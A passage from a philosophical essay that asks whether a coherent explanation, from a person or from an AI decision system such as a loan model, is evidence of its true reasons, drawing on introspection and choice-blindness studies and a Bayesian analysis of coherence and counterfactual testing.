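Participants correctly reported what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where the real influences were the obvious ones, but observers' guesses also had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. On the other ratings, participants' reports were largely unrelated to the real effects but still agreed with the observers' guesses. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a plausible account of one's own judgement is accurate only when the true cause happens to be a plausible one.

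They acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't show that people could never report their mental processes accurately.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further, calling their review of earlier research selective and arguing that their data may reflect cues about how participants were expected to respond. It also objects to using agreement with observers as evidence that people lack access to their own thinking, because participants might know directly what influenced their rating of intelligence while observers guess it correctly. A reanalysis of the job application study's data also found evidence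 that participants had some access.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report. Davidson's distinction suggests how this mistake could arise. Suppose a shopper thought the last pair looked sheerer, and chose it because she wanted sheer stockings. Even if its position caused her to think so, she would be right about her reason and wrong about the stockings. The study doesn't show whether this happened.

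A later experiment avoids this difficulty for some of the participants' answers. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which of each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when their answers in later interviews are counted.

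Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. In one of the researchers' illustrations, someone who chose a blonde woman says he chose her for her dark hair, which can't have been his reason. Raters also found no difference between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices in how certain, detailed or emotional they were, so a listener couldn't have used these qualities to tell them apart.

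Hall and colleagues repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so. A better objection is that the experiment doesn't measure how often people are wrong about their reasons for choices nobody has tampered with. Participants had little reason to suspect a card trick, and may have trusted the photograph in their hand over their memory. Many of their explanations were too general to assign to either face, and some described the face they had really chosen. Johansson and colleagues mention that one could suspect ordinary explanations too, but call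 this a radical reading. The experiment does show that people can sincerely give a coherent reason they never acted on, which is enough to cast doubt on the second premise.

### When coherence is evidence

Coherence is evidence that an account is true only if true accounts are coherent more often than false ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the account is true) / P(evidence if the account is false)

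Suppose an account is initially as likely to be true as false, and that 98% of true accounts and 95% of false ones are coherent. (All the numbers in this part are invented.) Out of 100 true accounts and 100 false ones, 98 and 95 will be coherent. The probability that a coherent account is true is therefore 98/193, or 50.8%, so its coherence is almost no evidence that it is true.

We can test an account by changing the fact it cites, rerunning the model, and checking whether the output changes as the account implies. Suppose 90% of true accounts and 30% of false ones pass. A false account might pass if, for example, it attributes the decision to the applicant renting her home, and the tester makes her a homeowner in a different postcode. Of the 120 accounts that pass, 90 are true, so the probability that a passing account is true rises to 75%.

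| Result | If true | If false | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent | 98% | 95% | 50.8% | 10.3% |
| Incoherent | 2% | 5% | 28.6% | 4.3% |
| Passes the counterfactual test | 90% | 30% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Fails the counterfactual test | 10% | 70% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

The last column applies when exactly one of ten equally likely accounts is true. In that case, an account that passes the test is still more likely to be false than true.

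These results depend mainly on how often false accounts are coherent. If only 20% were, a coherent account would have an 83% chance of being true (98/118). A 20% rate may be realistic for a witness who has to answer hours of detailed questions, because a false story is hard to keep consistent. It is much less realistic for a paragraph from a language model, which can write a sensible reason for almost any answer.

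Coherence is weaker evidence of truth when a writer can discard incoherent drafts. Suppose that a false draft has a 45% chance of being coherent, so that a single coherent account would be true with a probability of 98/143, or 68.5%. If the writer of a false account can try up to five times, the chance of ending up with a coherent one rises to 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%, although the drafts are no more accurate. The probability that a coherent account is true then falls to 50.8%.

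### Incoherence and repeated tests

Incoherence still counts against an account. In the table, it lowers the probability from 50% to 28.6%, a much larger change than the increase from coherence. If the letter gives a missed payment as the reason and the records show none, that explanation can't be true as it stands. But an accurate account can seem incoherent because the system did something strange, such as subtracting risk for asthma, and rejecting that account would be a mistake.

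This reply shows that explanations can still be used for screening. A loan officer doesn't need to run any tests to reject a letter that contradicts the file, but she can't approve a letter just because it's consistent with the file.

A stronger reply is that an account can be coherent with many cases. If each test is passed by 90% of true accounts and 30% of false ones, and the results are independent, two passes raise the probability that an account is true from 50% to 90%, and three raise it to 96.4%. The tests have to differ, though, because if the tester keeps moving the applicant to addresses with unlisted postcodes, the false account about renting will pass every time.

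Accounts that pass varied tests can help people predict a system's outputs, find faults and contest decisions. The evidence for these accounts comes from rerunning the system, so an account that merely sounds right lacks that evidence. Even passing the tests may not reveal the steps the system took, since two different calculations can give the same outputs in every case anyone tries.

### Judging a justification on its merits

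Another reply is that an account's origin doesn't matter if we only want to know whether the output is justified. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. Babic and colleagues take this view of AI decisions in general. They think that a good explanation requires motivating reasons, which post-hoc methods can't provide, but that a justification requires only normative reasons. They argue that people can trust a model without being able to explain it if the model is reliable and its use is justifiable.

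Babic and colleagues compare this to an American appeal court. The judges normally accept the facts as the trial court found them, and check for legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. They don't try to discover the trial judge's true motives. Babic and colleagues also point out that nobody fully understands how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

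Understanding a system isn't enough to justify trusting it either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent method for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Nobody should trust this method, even though everyone could understand it. Babic and colleagues would judge such a system by whether there is an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms.

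On this reply, explanations can still serve as arguments for accepting an output. If explanation A gives a good enough ground for refusing a loan, the refusal may be justified even though the model didn't base it on that ground. But the bank would then have to apply the same ground to everyone, including the colleague who had also missed a payment and got the loan. Babic and colleagues' test would reveal this inconsistency because it covers how a system treats people as a group. A reader who checks only whether the applicant's letter gives a good reason would miss it.

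A justification also can't do everything that people want from an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, observes that the usual arguments for explainable AI often demand information about reasons that is hard or impossible to get from automated systems. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* notes that people use explanations to make the right changes to a decision-making process. An engineer who read explanation A and removed missed payments from the formula would leave the postcode rule in place. The applicant still wouldn't know whether the bank had refused her because of where she lives, however good its other grounds were.

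### The double-standard objection

The remaining reply is that this standard is stricter than the one we apply to people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They review evidence that much human decision-making is also opaque, and argue that AI is not much worse in some respects and is better in others.

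People seem to hold humans and algorithms to different standards. In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022) reports that the researchers attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out and rejects an argument by Zerilli and colleagues. Its first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. Its second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent. An obvious objection to the second premise is that if the reasons of officials and machines are both hidden, we might demand more transparency from both.

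Others doubt the first premise. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human decisions are sometimes significantly more transparent than algorithmic ones. People who state a reason often feel bound to live up to it. A loan officer who says she refuses anyone with a missed payment is under some pressure to refuse the next such applicant, whereas printing explanation A doesn't change how the model treats anyone. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

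Zerilli and colleagues' objection is persuasive against anyone who demands a complete account of a model's calculations before accepting any explanation, since we don't demand an account of a loan officer's brain activity before accepting his. The objection supports using short explanations from machines where we would accept them from people, for example as a first answer that a loan applicant can then question.

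But it doesn't support the second premise of the argument from coherence. The evidence that people are opaque includes the studies of stockings and swapped photographs, in which coherent accounts were often false. If we apply the same standard to people and models, we should be more suspicious of the loan officer's account too. When the decision matters, we can compare his account with how he treated similar applicants, just as we can rerun the model with a different postcode.
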